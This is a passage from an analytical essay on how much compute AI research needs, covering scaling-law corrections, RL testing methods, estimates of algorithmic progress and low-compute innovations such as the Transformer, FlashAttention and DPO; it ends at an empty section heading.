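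This is about 1.6 per cent for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and about 56 per cent for one that succeeds once in twenty. With the first model, nearly all the compute goes to problems it learns nothing from, so the same method could look useless on that model and excellent on the second. Easier problems would lower the threshold, but the researcher would have to know to try them.

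Such thresholds give an advantage to labs that can experiment above them. But they depend on how capable the test model is, so a lab with little compute by today's standards may be well above a threshold that no lab could reach a few years ago. If a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP, the smaller lab's largest tests in the worked example take 10^24 each. That is more compute than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, one of the leading models of 2022.

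### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

Chinchilla came out of the best-documented case in which small experiments misled the field. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, examined how to get the lowest error from a given amount of compute. A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. The training compute is roughly

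C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. For the same compute, a model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as many tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text to compute raised to the power 0.27. By this rule, a lab with ten times as much compute should make its model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

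Developers followed this advice and built very large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly less text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind revisited the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and analysed the results in three ways. In the simplest, they chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of different sizes with each. An intermediate size worked best at each budget, because smaller models learned too little from their text and larger ones were trained on too little text. They then tracked how the best size changed as the budget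 grew.

All three analyses suggested that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a lab should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. The team predicted that, with Gopher's compute budget, a model a quarter of the size trained on about four times as much text would do better. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests.

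The prediction held at Gopher's compute budget, which was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues don't give the total compute for their 400 experiments in the main account, but ten runs at the largest of those nine budgets would have taken about 5 per cent of the compute used for Gopher. A lab that knows what to measure can learn a great deal about a large run from small experiments.

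Kaplan and colleagues had also used small experiments but got a different answer. To find out why, Porian and colleagues, most of them at universities, trained over 900 models. They began by copying the 2020 method, then corrected one possible fault after another and recalculated the exponent that links the best model size to compute. They did this on two collections of web text.

| Method | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
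|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 method | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Instead keep the learning rate constant after warm-up, but tune it and the batch size for each model size | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The copy's exponents are higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues got that figure by adjusting an initial 0.88 for the effects of batch size. When Porian and colleagues made a similar adjustment, they got 0.72.

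The first error was that Kaplan and colleagues didn't count the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a prediction of the next token. This layer accounts for about 10 per cent of the compute in a large model, but about 90 per cent in the smallest. Leaving it out made the small models look much smaller than they were, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did.

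The second fault was that the warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. Many of the small models should have trained on fewer tokens than that in total. They had to train for longer than was ideal to finish the warm-up, so at low budgets the best choice appeared to be an unusually small model trained on a lot of text.

Finally, each training step used about half a million tokens. That suited large models, but runs with little compute had only a few hundred steps. All three faults distorted the results most at the smallest scales. The points still lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so nobody could tell from the fit that the slope was wrong.

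*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up much of a small model. Pearce and Song used the 2022 formula to simulate experiments at the model sizes tested in 2020, excluding the same parameters. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the formula supports a value near 0.5. They also trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary.

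Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested another cause, namely that Kaplan and colleagues did not match the learning rate's decline to the length of each run. Both later studies found that this made little difference, so DeepMind had found and corrected the error without fully understanding its cause.

Both sides of the argument about compute can cite this history. A lab with plenty of compute discovered the error after training models ten times larger than any in the 2020 study, and then confirmed it by training Chinchilla. But Porian and colleagues recovered the same law from models with at most 901 million parameters. The largest compute budget in their analysis was 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at half speed could complete in less than a day. Chinchilla's was about 23,000 times larger. A careful small team could therefore have found the correct law in 2020.

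It is less certain that a small team would have done so. Porian and colleagues knew that two respected studies disagreed, and they knew which answer had worked in a large model. Without Chinchilla, a small team that found an exponent of 0.5 would have had trouble convincing others that OpenAI was wrong. The team would also have needed to suspect settings that looked harmless, such as the length of the warm-up.

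Even with 400 models, small errors in fitting can change a law. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the 2022 study and corrected small errors in how DeepMind had fitted one of its formulas. According to Pearce and Song, the new values move that formula's exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, closer to the results of the other two analyses. *Chinchilla Scaling* also cites later research in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text. A law fitted to one collection of text may therefore be inaccurate for a lab that uses another.

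Even a correct scaling law identifies the best choice only for the goal researchers set. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises the error for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often train small models on far more text than this, because a small model is cheaper to serve.

### Testing methods for reinforcement learning

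Researchers have spent years refining scaling laws for pre-training, but comparable methods for reinforcement learning are far less developed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tried to develop one at Meta in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips.

They measured the share of mathematics problems a model solves, R, and fitted it to an S-shaped curve:

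R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the model's score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used so far and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises.

A method that improves quickly at first can have a lower ceiling than one that improves slowly. Suppose two methods both start at a score of 0.1 and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and makes half its gain in 2,000 chip-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.6 but needs 5,000 chip-hours to make half its gain. After 2,000 chip-hours, the first method scores 0.30 and the second 0.24. After 50,000, the second is ahead, with 0.55 against 0.48. A lab that ran only the shorter test would pick the wrong method, unless it could estimate the ceilings from the early part of each curve.

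Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this kind. Small batches did better at first, but large batches overtook them. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 while working on a problem slowed early progress but raised the final score.

Their testing sequence resembled the one in the worked example:

- They first tried individual changes on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours per run. Some methods became unstable beyond that point.
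- They combined the best choices into one method, ScaleRL. To check each component, they removed it and trained the model again, at 16,000 chip-hours per run.
- They trained the model with the full method for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

They also repeated one experiment three times to measure random variation, and found that the estimated ceiling could vary by about 0.02 in either direction (ScaleRL's ceiling was 0.61). Two methods whose ceilings differ by 0.01 are therefore effectively tied.

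The removal tests showed again that the effect of one improvement depends on which others are in use. In the starting method, doing the last layer's arithmetic with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. With the other improvements in place, removing this one made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. It mattered again when the team applied ScaleRL to a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, so a lab that had dropped it to keep its code simple would have gotten worse results at that scale.

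Khatri and colleagues extrapolated only a short distance, typically to twice the compute used for the fit and to nearly three times for Scout. DeepMind, by contrast, had predicted the best model size at about 190 times its largest test budget. Khatri's team also had to ignore roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours of each run because including them made the fits less stable, so using the method in this form requires runs well beyond that point.

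Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 chip-hours in total. They mention that DeepSeek used a quarter as many, on older chips, for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. They complain that the need for such large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community". But at $3 per chip-hour, the upper price that Denain and Wu assumed for H800s, the study would cost $1.2 million, or less than 1 per cent of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. GB200s probably cost more to rent, but a company like MiniMax could afford the study even at several times that price. MiniMax also doesn't need to repeat it, because Khatri and colleagues published their results.

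### Making small tests more informative

A lab can get more from small tests by removing some of the errors that make them misleading. Poor tuning caused much of the error in the 2020 scaling law, but tuning a full-sized model directly takes a lot of compute, because trying 50 combinations of settings would take 50 full-sized runs. If the best settings for a small model also worked for a large one, 50 tests that each used a thousandth of the compute of a full-sized run would together use only a twentieth of it.

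A learning rate that suits a narrow neural network ordinarily doesn't carry over to a wider one. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. With Adam, a common training algorithm, each step changes every connection by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate. If the layers are twice as wide, twice as many changes add up, and the unit's output can move about twice as far, which can make the model unstable.

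Maximal update parametrisation (μP) compensates for this. As a model gets wider, μP lowers the learning rate of the hidden layers by the same factor, and adjusts the starting values of the connections and the scale of the output. If 0.01 is the best learning rate for layers 256 units wide, μP would use about 0.0006 for layers 16 times wider (4,096 units). Researchers can then tune a narrow model and transfer the settings to a wide one, which is called hyperparameter transfer.

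The basic calculation deals only with width. A larger model usually also has more layers, trains on more text and uses larger batches, and the best learning rate can change with each of these. A lab therefore has to check the transferred settings on models of intermediate size, or extend the method to cover the other changes.

Porian and colleagues used a more empirical method. They tried many learning rates and batch sizes on models with 5 to 108 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the best values. The law worked for somewhat larger models, up to their largest, which had 901 million parameters. Although they had tuned only on RefinedWeb, the settings also brought the exponent close to 0.5 on OpenWebText2. The search used about as much compute as an experiment to fit a scaling law, but it let them use a simpler training schedule that saved a similar amount.

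Their first attempt failed because they left one of Adam's other settings at its usual value, which worked poorly for small batches and obscured the pattern they were looking for. Clear trends appeared only when they varied that setting too. The result also covers models less than ten times the size of those they tuned, a modest increase compared with the jump from a small test to a frontier run.

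Better tuning gives an idea a fair test at each size, so it should reduce the number of false results. It can't show whether the idea's benefit will last at untested sizes, and it won't help when a model is too weak for reasoning training. Testing ideas for reasoning training requires a capable model, but a lab can download one and run only the reinforcement learning itself. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, that stage used less than 4 per cent as much compute as pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues.

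## Why some innovations are worth more to labs with more compute

The main evidence that some innovations bring larger gains in larger training runs comes from research into why algorithmic progress has been so fast.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a scaling law in which algorithmic progress makes each parameter and token of training text more effective every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

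Halving every eight months cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Ho and colleagues extrapolated this trend to get a total gain of about 22,000×. Later work often gives this as the gain for 2012 to 2023, but their extrapolation starts in 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they knew. They call the extrapolation naive because no gain in their data reaches even 10,000×. They also warn that recent innovations might do little for much smaller models.

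Later estimates are mostly higher and no more certain. Epoch AI's essay on the subject, also by Anson Ho, lists central estimates of 3× to 20× a year, with intervals that range from about 1.1× to 300×. Ho's best guess is 10×, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so all these estimates rely on data from few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), one of the studies Ho lists, had too little data to check whether progress depended on scale.

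The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance level researchers track. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60 per cent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved about every three weeks. One would expect this difference if newer methods saved the most compute in the largest training runs.

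Progress of 10× a year would have brought about a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. As Ho points out, the two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

### How a gain can grow with compute

Suppose that an old and a new algorithm each follow a power law. No model can predict every next word, so some of the error is irreducible, and the laws describe only the rest:

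old algorithm: L = a₁ × C^(−b₁)

new algorithm: L = a₂ × C^(−b₂)

To find the gain, take the error that the old algorithm reaches with compute C, work out how much compute the new one needs to reach the same error, and divide C by the result:

gain = (a₁ ÷ a₂)^(1/b₂) × C^(1 − b₁/b₂).

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports such a gain when comparing a new design with a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. The fitted exponents agree to three digits, and the measured gain stays between 1.13 and 1.29 across four scales, with no trend.

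If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing with compute as long as both laws hold. Even with exponents as close as b₁ = 0.067 and b₂ = 0.093, the gain is proportional to C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.9.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Those two exponents come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT. They first tried to account for the 22,000× with ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer.

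Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87×, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps a network's internal signals in a stable range. Using the Adam training algorithm instead of a simpler one brought 1.67×, and a newer way of encoding word order brought 1.44×. None of the other changes reached 1.2×. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM (long short-term memory, a design that reads text one token at a time) to the Transformer, came to only 7.9×. When Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total was still only about 76×.

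The ablations covered a single small scale, so the team next trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The LSTM had a scaling exponent of 0.067, and a modern Transformer had 0.093. A "retro" Transformer, with four later refinements reversed, had 0.089. Most of the increase therefore came from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer.

At the error level used to compare the ablated models, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. At a lower error, which takes larger runs to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute of notable models in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times.

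Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 60× gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, who were quoting an earlier translation experiment. Ho and colleagues' own estimate for the Transformer was 7.2×, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. In their formula, the Transformer lowers the reducible error by the same percentage at every scale, so the estimate could not have shown a steeper slope. They also tried formulas with exponents that changed over time, which fitted the data about equally well.

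The second scale-dependent gain came from Chinchilla's correction of the balance between model size and training text. The old rule made models too large by a factor that grew with compute, so abandoning it saved more in larger runs. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction improved compute efficiency by about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they use for a notable model in 2023. These estimates hold only if developers had been following the old rule, which is unclear for many models.

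The team then combined the gains at the 2023 level of compute. Because gains multiply, the table divides the total using their logarithms, which add up.

| Change | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including an assumed 2× for mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent. The total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of about 6.5, and the team thinks better data, further innovations or errors in its exponents might explain the gap. At 10^16 FLOP, the same method gives a total gain of only about 20×.

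These figures are from the current version of the paper. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of an earlier version, gives the two changes' combined share as 91 per cent at 2025 levels of compute. Some commentary still uses the earlier figures.

### What follows for large and small labs

With these exponents, a published idea can still help the largest lab most. If two labs both used LSTMs and one had ten times the compute, the larger lab's reducible error would be about 14 per cent lower than the smaller lab's. If both switched to Transformers, it would be about 19 per cent lower. The smaller lab also benefits from the switch, but less. Matching the larger lab's Transformer results with LSTMs would take about 24 times as much compute as matching the smaller lab's, up from the original ten.

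Some measured progress may also come from growing compute rather than new discoveries. The training compute of notable models has grown by about 4.1× a year, and the advantage of the Transformer, invented in 2017, over the LSTM grows with it. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in how much compute each receives. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×, so by that measure there is no progress. An estimate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless we know which algorithm was used for comparison.

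Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, uses the paper's earlier figures to estimate what would have happened if compute had stopped growing. The gain reaches 21,400× by 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but it would have been 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The compute needed for a given error would then have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7.

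This doesn't show that finding such innovations takes a lot of compute, because Gundlach and colleagues compared designs that other people had already invented. They suggest that labs could miss a scale-dependent innovation because its gain looks modest in a small test. Forethought argues that large runs make these innovations easier to notice. It says that if the Transformer had remained undiscovered until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten the LSTM by a wide margin. But Gundlach and colleagues, who knew what to look for, needed only small tests to detect the Transformer's steeper slope. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

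Labs may also have found innovations that suit large runs because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers who expected compute to keep growing had little reason to search for algorithms that do best in small runs. A lab with a fixed budget might search for them, as academic groups already do to some extent. If so, the history of the field is weaker evidence of what compute-poor labs could achieve than it seems.

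### The limits of the extrapolation

The models in the scaling experiments had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the largest was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves by several orders of magnitude to reach 2023 levels of compute. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho describes the earlier version as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude".

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. When the team changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent without fixing any measured point, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues write that the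 study shows "conclusively" that progress has favoured large scales. That seems fair for the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect at frontier scale remains very uncertain.

The exponents could also be wrong because of poor tuning, as the 2020 scaling law was. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate separately for each design, and they tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the one-layer version at every size. However, they trained every model on passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts. If so, the experiments understate that advantage.

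Research on other designs is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, and others in which changing the design barely affected the exponent. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, says that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of the design. The similar exponents of the retro and modern Transformers are consistent with this, though replacing the LSTM was a much larger change than adjusting such details.

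No published study seems to have repeated the LSTM comparison at larger scales, but the Transformer may not be the only innovation whose gains grow with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes changes to the Transformer that improve its exponent, with gains that increase with scale. Forethought argues that the constant 2× for mixture of experts is too low, citing estimates of 7× at 10^22 FLOP from one paper and 20× at 10^20 FLOP from another. In both papers the gain grows with compute, although the estimates differ widely. Replacing the 2× with 7× would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360× to about 12,000×.

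### Whether the historical estimates are biased

The 22,000× figure that the team set out to explain may be wrong. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that Ho and colleagues treated all labs in a given year as having equally good algorithms. But some labs have better algorithms than others, and a lab may choose the size of a run after seeing how well its algorithms work.

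The resulting bias could make progress look faster or slower than it was. If labs with excellent algorithms typically release leading models without using much training data, the estimates attribute too little of the improvement to scale and too much to the passage of time, so progress looks too fast. But the labs with the best algorithms may also have the most data, which would make progress look too slow. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year appeared as 93 per cent in the first case and 16.5 per cent in the second.

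Whitfill made a rough estimate of the bias by comparing two estimates of the exponent that measures how strongly the error responds to more data. The exponent is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from historical data. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so their rate could be about nine times too high. They attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill calls his calculation "very much a first-pass argument".

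If the whole rate were nine times too high, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the 22,000× gain would shrink to about 3×. But Gundlach and colleagues measured a 29× gain for the Transformer alone, so the true correction is probably much smaller. The direction of the bias also depends on whether labs with more compute find better algorithms, which is disputed. If they do, the largest runs will tend to use the best algorithms, which makes the historical estimates too low.

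### How much progress came from better data

Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from algorithms that make better use of it. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments don't measure gains from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks developers use to test their models.

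Millidge bases this on experience in the field and gives no detailed measurements, but he proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a similar experiment, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, in September 2026. They combined model designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was worth 12×, while switching from the 2019 design and methods to those of 2025 was worth 3.7×.

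Multiplying the two gains gives 44×. But when Patel and Han changed both, they found that efficiency improved by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. As in the MIT ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

This result is consistent with the MIT study. The oldest design Patel and Han tested was GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to the Transformer, which accounts for most of the MIT total. Both teams found that later refinements to the Transformer did little for the efficiency of small models. Patel and Han think the refinements may have mattered more by making very large runs possible, since many of them keep training stable or save memory, but they did not test this.

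Better data may help smaller labs more than larger ones. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a lab with a lot of compute has to train on the same text many times, which works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper that found the benefit of filtering falls as compute rises, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that holds in general, some of the 12× would disappear at frontier scale, and published work on filtering would narrow the gap between labs.

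Better data also explains recent progress more easily than growing compute does. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay, Ho observes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, which neither experiment covered. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably also brings larger gains at larger scales, but knows of no study that has measured how those gains change with compute.

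## Key ideas from teams with little compute

Barnett's catalogue is more useful for judging how much compute it took to find new designs than the measurements of scale-dependent gains, which compare designs that already existed. The catalogue estimates the compute used in the paper that introduced each innovation. Several of the best-known ideas in AI took very little compute.

### What 36 innovations took to find

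About half of the 36 pre-training innovations in Barnett's catalogue would fit under a cap at GPT-2's training compute, and about half would fit under a cap of eight H100s, but the two caps would rule out different innovations.

Nine of the 36 ideas took hardly any operations to test. Eight of these are faster or leaner ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers only had to time a few training steps and check that the results matched. Some still needed a lot of hardware. When a lab trains a model on many chips, each chip normally stores its own copy of the model and of the running averages that the training algorithm uses. Microsoft's ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) gives each chip a different part to store, which lets the same chips train a much larger model. Testing ZeRO took few operations but the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a cap of eight H100s would have ruled it out even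 though a cap on total operations would have allowed it. Another method, which combines three ways of dividing a model among chips, used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Published experiments have also grown. Compute per innovation rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding the nine innovations that used negligible compute. Computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.3× a year, so the cost roughly doubled annually. Barnett projects that if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

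The recent innovations in his catalogue took more compute than most of the older ones. Of the 36 innovations, 21 took less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, but none of the eight from 2024 did, and seven of those eight took more than 6 × 10^22. The hardware result also mostly describes older work, because the catalogue has no hardware figure for 13 innovations, including all eight from 2024.

This growth doesn't prove that new ideas need larger experiments. Teams with more hardware used more operations, and a team with 1,000 chips will probably run larger experiments than a team with eight, even if smaller ones would be enough.

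The recent experiments were also inexpensive by a company's standards. The published experiments behind all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1. On H800s at 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $3.3 million, or about 2 per cent of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, excluding final training runs, was more than a thousand times that cost.

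### AlexNet and the Transformer

AlexNet, a neural network that recognises the contents of photographs, persuaded most computer vision researchers to adopt neural networks. Krizhevsky and Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, developed it with their adviser, Hinton. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how they trained it in 2012 on 1.2 million labelled images. In that year's ImageNet contest, its five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

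Each AlexNet training run took five or six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for video games. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) reports that Krizhevsky kept the computer in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. At most about 70 such runs fit in a year, so the whole project may have used up to 70 times the compute of the run in the AlexNet paper, which is still only a year's use of two gaming cards.

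The team's hardware was modest, but the experiment was large for its time. Krizhevsky and colleagues called AlexNet "one of the largest convolutional neural networks to date". They had to split it between two graphics cards because it did not fit in the memory of one, and they expected better results from faster chips and larger datasets. They also relied on ImageNet, which a Stanford team had spent about three years assembling, paying online workers to label the pictures.

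The Transformer took more compute than AlexNet but was small beside rival systems. In an LSTM, each step has to wait for the one before. A Transformer relates all the tokens to each other at once. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. In symbols,

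attention = softmax(Q × Kᵀ ÷ √d) × V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Chips can do these calculations for all the tokens in parallel, which makes training much faster.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained the models in *Attention Is All You Need* on one machine with eight P100 chips. The smaller version took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days. In English-to-French translation, the larger model beat a combination of older networks that had used about 50 times as much compute. Barnett estimates 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all the models in the paper, which one H100 at half speed could perform in less than a day.

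"Attention Is All You Need" came from Google, however, which had far more compute than it used for this paper. According to the paper's note on contributions, Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants", and others spent long days replacing the team's software, which the team credits with speeding up the research enormously. The training on eight chips was therefore part of a larger effort. Google and OpenAI then paid for the much larger Transformers that showed how well the design scaled.

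### FlashAttention

FlashAttention computes the same results as ordinary attention in less time. Attention weights form a table with a row and a column for every token, so the table grows with the square of the text's length. For one layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 processing 64 texts of 1,024 tokens, the tables contain about a billion numbers. Ordinary software writes them to the chip's main memory and reads them back several times, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. On an A100, the main memory moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second, while the small, fast memory next to the processors moves about 19.

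*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to avoid storing the full table. The program loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, computes its contribution to the result, and moves on to the next block. The weights must add up to one across all the tokens, but the program hasn't loaded the later blocks yet, so it keeps a running total of the weights and rescales the result as it goes. Suppose the first block has a total weight of 2 and an average value of 5, and the second has a total weight of 6 and an average value of 9. The combined average is (2 × 5 + 6 × 9) ÷ 8 = 8, the same as if the program had processed both blocks together.

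Training also involves working backwards through the network, which normally requires the stored table. FlashAttention instead recomputes the parts of the table it needs. In one test on an A100, this raised the number of operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. A measure of algorithmic progress that counts only FLOP would show a decline.

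The gain for a whole training run was smaller, because attention is only part of the computation. Training a small GPT-2 on eight A100s took 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using a popular software library and 4.7 days using Nvidia's optimised code. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, gives a typical speed-up of two to three times over standard attention software.

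Most of the FlashAttention team worked at Stanford. Barnett estimates that the published experiments used 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about a thousandth of the training compute of Chinchilla, which DeepMind announced the same year. Public agencies paid for much of the work, but Dao and colleagues also thank many companies, including Google and Microsoft, for money or cloud credits. They also built on existing Nvidia code. Since the method leaves the model's output unchanged apart from rounding, nobody had to train a huge model to check that it would still learn well, and Meta could adopt it for Llama 3 with little risk.

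### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler way to train a model on people's judgements of its answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the main model produce answers that the second model scores highly, while limiting how much the main model changes.

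*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by a team at Stanford, replaces both stages with one. It relies on a mathematical fact about the older method. If training finds the best possible model, one can work backwards from that model to the scores that produced it. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the starting model was. DPO can therefore adjust the main model directly to fit people's choices. For a question where people preferred answer A to answer B, it minimises

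−log σ(β × [log(p(A) ÷ p₀(A)) − log(p(B) ÷ p₀(B))]),

where p is the probability of an answer under the model in training and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how far the model may drift. At first p equals p₀, so the formula gives even odds that people prefer A. Training raises those odds by making A more likely relative to B.

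In the team's tests, DPO matched or beat the older methods with almost no tuning. How well the result would carry over to unfamiliar questions was unclear. Overtraining might have caused a slight fall in performance during one experiment.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) came from a derivation, and testing it took little compute. The team's models had up to 6 billion parameters. By the usual formula, training a model of that size on 100 million tokens of comparisons would take 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or about four hours on one H100 at a quarter of its full speed. But DPO starts from a pre-trained model, and pre-training one that size on 400 billion tokens would take 4,000 times as much compute. University researchers could test DPO because others had released trained models for free. Meta later used it on the much larger Llama 3.

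### Muon

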